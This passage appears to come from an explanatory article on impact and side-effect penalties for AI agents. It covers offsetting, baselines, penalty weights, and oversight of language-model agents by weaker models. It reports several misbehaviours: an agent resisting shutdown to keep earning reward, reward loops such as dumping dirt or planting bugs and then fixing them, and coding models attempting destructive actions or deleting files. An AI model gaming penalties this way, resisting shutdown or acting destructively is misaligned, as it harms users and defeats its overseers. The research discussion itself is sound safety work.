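Lindner and colleagues accept the distinction but consider the problem unsolved, and they raise three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to accept other damage that comes with the rewarded state. Many tasks have no clear end point, and the agent earns rewards along the way. An agent that keeps earning points after finishing its job also has a reason to resist being switched off.

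How much these objections matter depends on the job. If there are two ways to save the vase, the penalty still favours the less damaging one, so the first objection matters mainly when every way of keeping the reward does harm. The second matters little for a floor, because an owner can score its condition at any moment. The third is a problem for a machine that stops receiving reward when it is switched off. Scoring the floor until the end of a fixed shift, whether or not the machine is running, would reduce its incentive to stay on, though a machine with work left to do would still get more reward by doing so.

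Other proposals change the baseline instead. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent saves the vase, the baseline restarts with the vase already off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the shop, the reward arrives only at the end, so the agent still has a reason to close the door. This assumes that rewards are rare and mark real progress. A cleaning agent that earns a point per square would restart its baseline after every square it cleaned, including those it had dirtied itself.

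Lindner and colleagues propose using cause and effect to decide what the agent may undo. The vase survives because the agent completed its task, so the agent should leave it intact. The agent may close the door, which was opened before the task was complete. This approach requires a causal model of the agent's surroundings and a definite goal, and they leave tasks without such a goal as an open question.

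Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, favour some short-term offsetting, such as closing the door on the way out, but warn against undoing changes made long ago, because other people may have come to depend on them. An agent could plan several steps at a time and compare each plan with doing nothing over the same period. It would then have a reason to tidy up before the plan ends, though damage that appeared later could still escape the penalty.

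Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, prove that the total size of their distance-impact penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In Naiff and Goel's formula for it, the penalty on each step has the form of a potential-based reward, with the distance from the baseline as the potential. An agent that opens a door and closes it again incurs no net penalty. Neither does a machine that dumps dirt and cleans it up, so under a gross count it keeps all the points from the loop.

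### A narrow range of useful penalties

Even with a suitable baseline and measure, the designer still has to choose the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight λ, under which the agent does almost nothing, and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be very small, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In the ten-square floor example, with the one-step baseline and a simple count of changed squares, lowering the weight β from 1.2 to 0.4 would skip every value that both permits cleaning and prevents the loop.

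The penalty can also measure the wrong thing. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a chemical plant's controller earns a reward for output and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this if the penalty depends only on mass. Alex Turner acknowledges a different limit in a comment on Vika's post. Attainable utility depends on what the agent itself could achieve, so the calculation would not include a vase on the other side of the planet.

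Larger simulations gave less encouraging results than the first gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested agents on building or removing patterns of cells without disturbing other patterns nearby. Penalties for side effects during training almost always made the agents worse at their tasks. On one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely prevented agents from finding the exit and made them no safer.

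*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that these methods have largely been limited to simple worlds because they require an agent to observe the full state of its surroundings, which a program working on the open internet cannot do. Relative reachability is even harder to apply because its exact form compares every situation with every other.

### Side effects and language models

Developers of language model agents mostly use instructions, permissions and targeted training instead. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the harm from an agent's mistakes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Neither passage gives a baseline or a formula, so the model has to judge what counts as a side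 effect.

Such rules don't always hold. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 could accidentally delete users' files, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. An engineering lead said this happened extremely rarely. The company responded with clearer instructions to the model, safer permission settings and more safeguards in the software around it.

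*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a program called POLAR that blocks an agent's actions if they would be hard to reverse, and another called Progent that gives each action only the permissions it needs. A guard like POLAR could stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a database, but it would probably let an agent plant a bug and then fix it, because version control makes both edits easy to reverse. Like relative reachability, the guard would have trouble catching this loop because the loop leaves future options intact.

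The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's work, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. This protects other people's work without any general measure of impact, but it does not reward the model for leaving its own finished work alone.

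*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the recent method closest to attainable utility preservation. Several weaker models oversee a stronger model by scoring each action it is considering. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. This avoids calculating what the agent could achieve in every possible future.

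Their method also adjusts λ during use. After each action,

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

where the loss measures the harm done, α is the rate of harm the owner will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so one violation balances nine harmless actions. Overman and Bayati prove that harm eventually averages no more than α, provided that the cautious alternative is always safe, that the overseers' scores distinguish other actions from it, and that someone can observe the losses.

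They also show that a λ of *B*/κ is always enough if no action is worth more than *B* points above the cautious alternative and every harmful action changes the overseers' total score by at least κ. Suppose dumping dirt earns 1 extra point, but the overseers consider a mess almost harmless if the machine can clean it up, and change their scores by only 0.01. The bound is then 100, close to the figure for relative reachability on the ten-square floor. If nobody records the dumping as a loss, λ falls with every round instead of rising.

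Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical choices. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated the possible moves and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, violations fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not much above the 35.0 from always making the safest move. This is good evidence that the weight can be adjusted automatically, at least where violations are easy to label, but the games did not reward the model for repairing damage it had caused.

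*The Helpful Agent Problem*, another study from 2026, examined teams of language model agents that do each other favours. A favour can help the agent that asks for it but break something belonging to a team that isn't present. The study reports that a penalty on such harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% in the favours designed to test for it. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points. The penalty targets a known harm rather than measuring change in general.

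The study also tested telling agents what their earlier edits had broken. When errors appeared, one version listed the files edited in the last round, and another identified the code responsible. The results suggest that this feedback helped agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. It could also prompt repairs that a one-step penalty fails to encourage.
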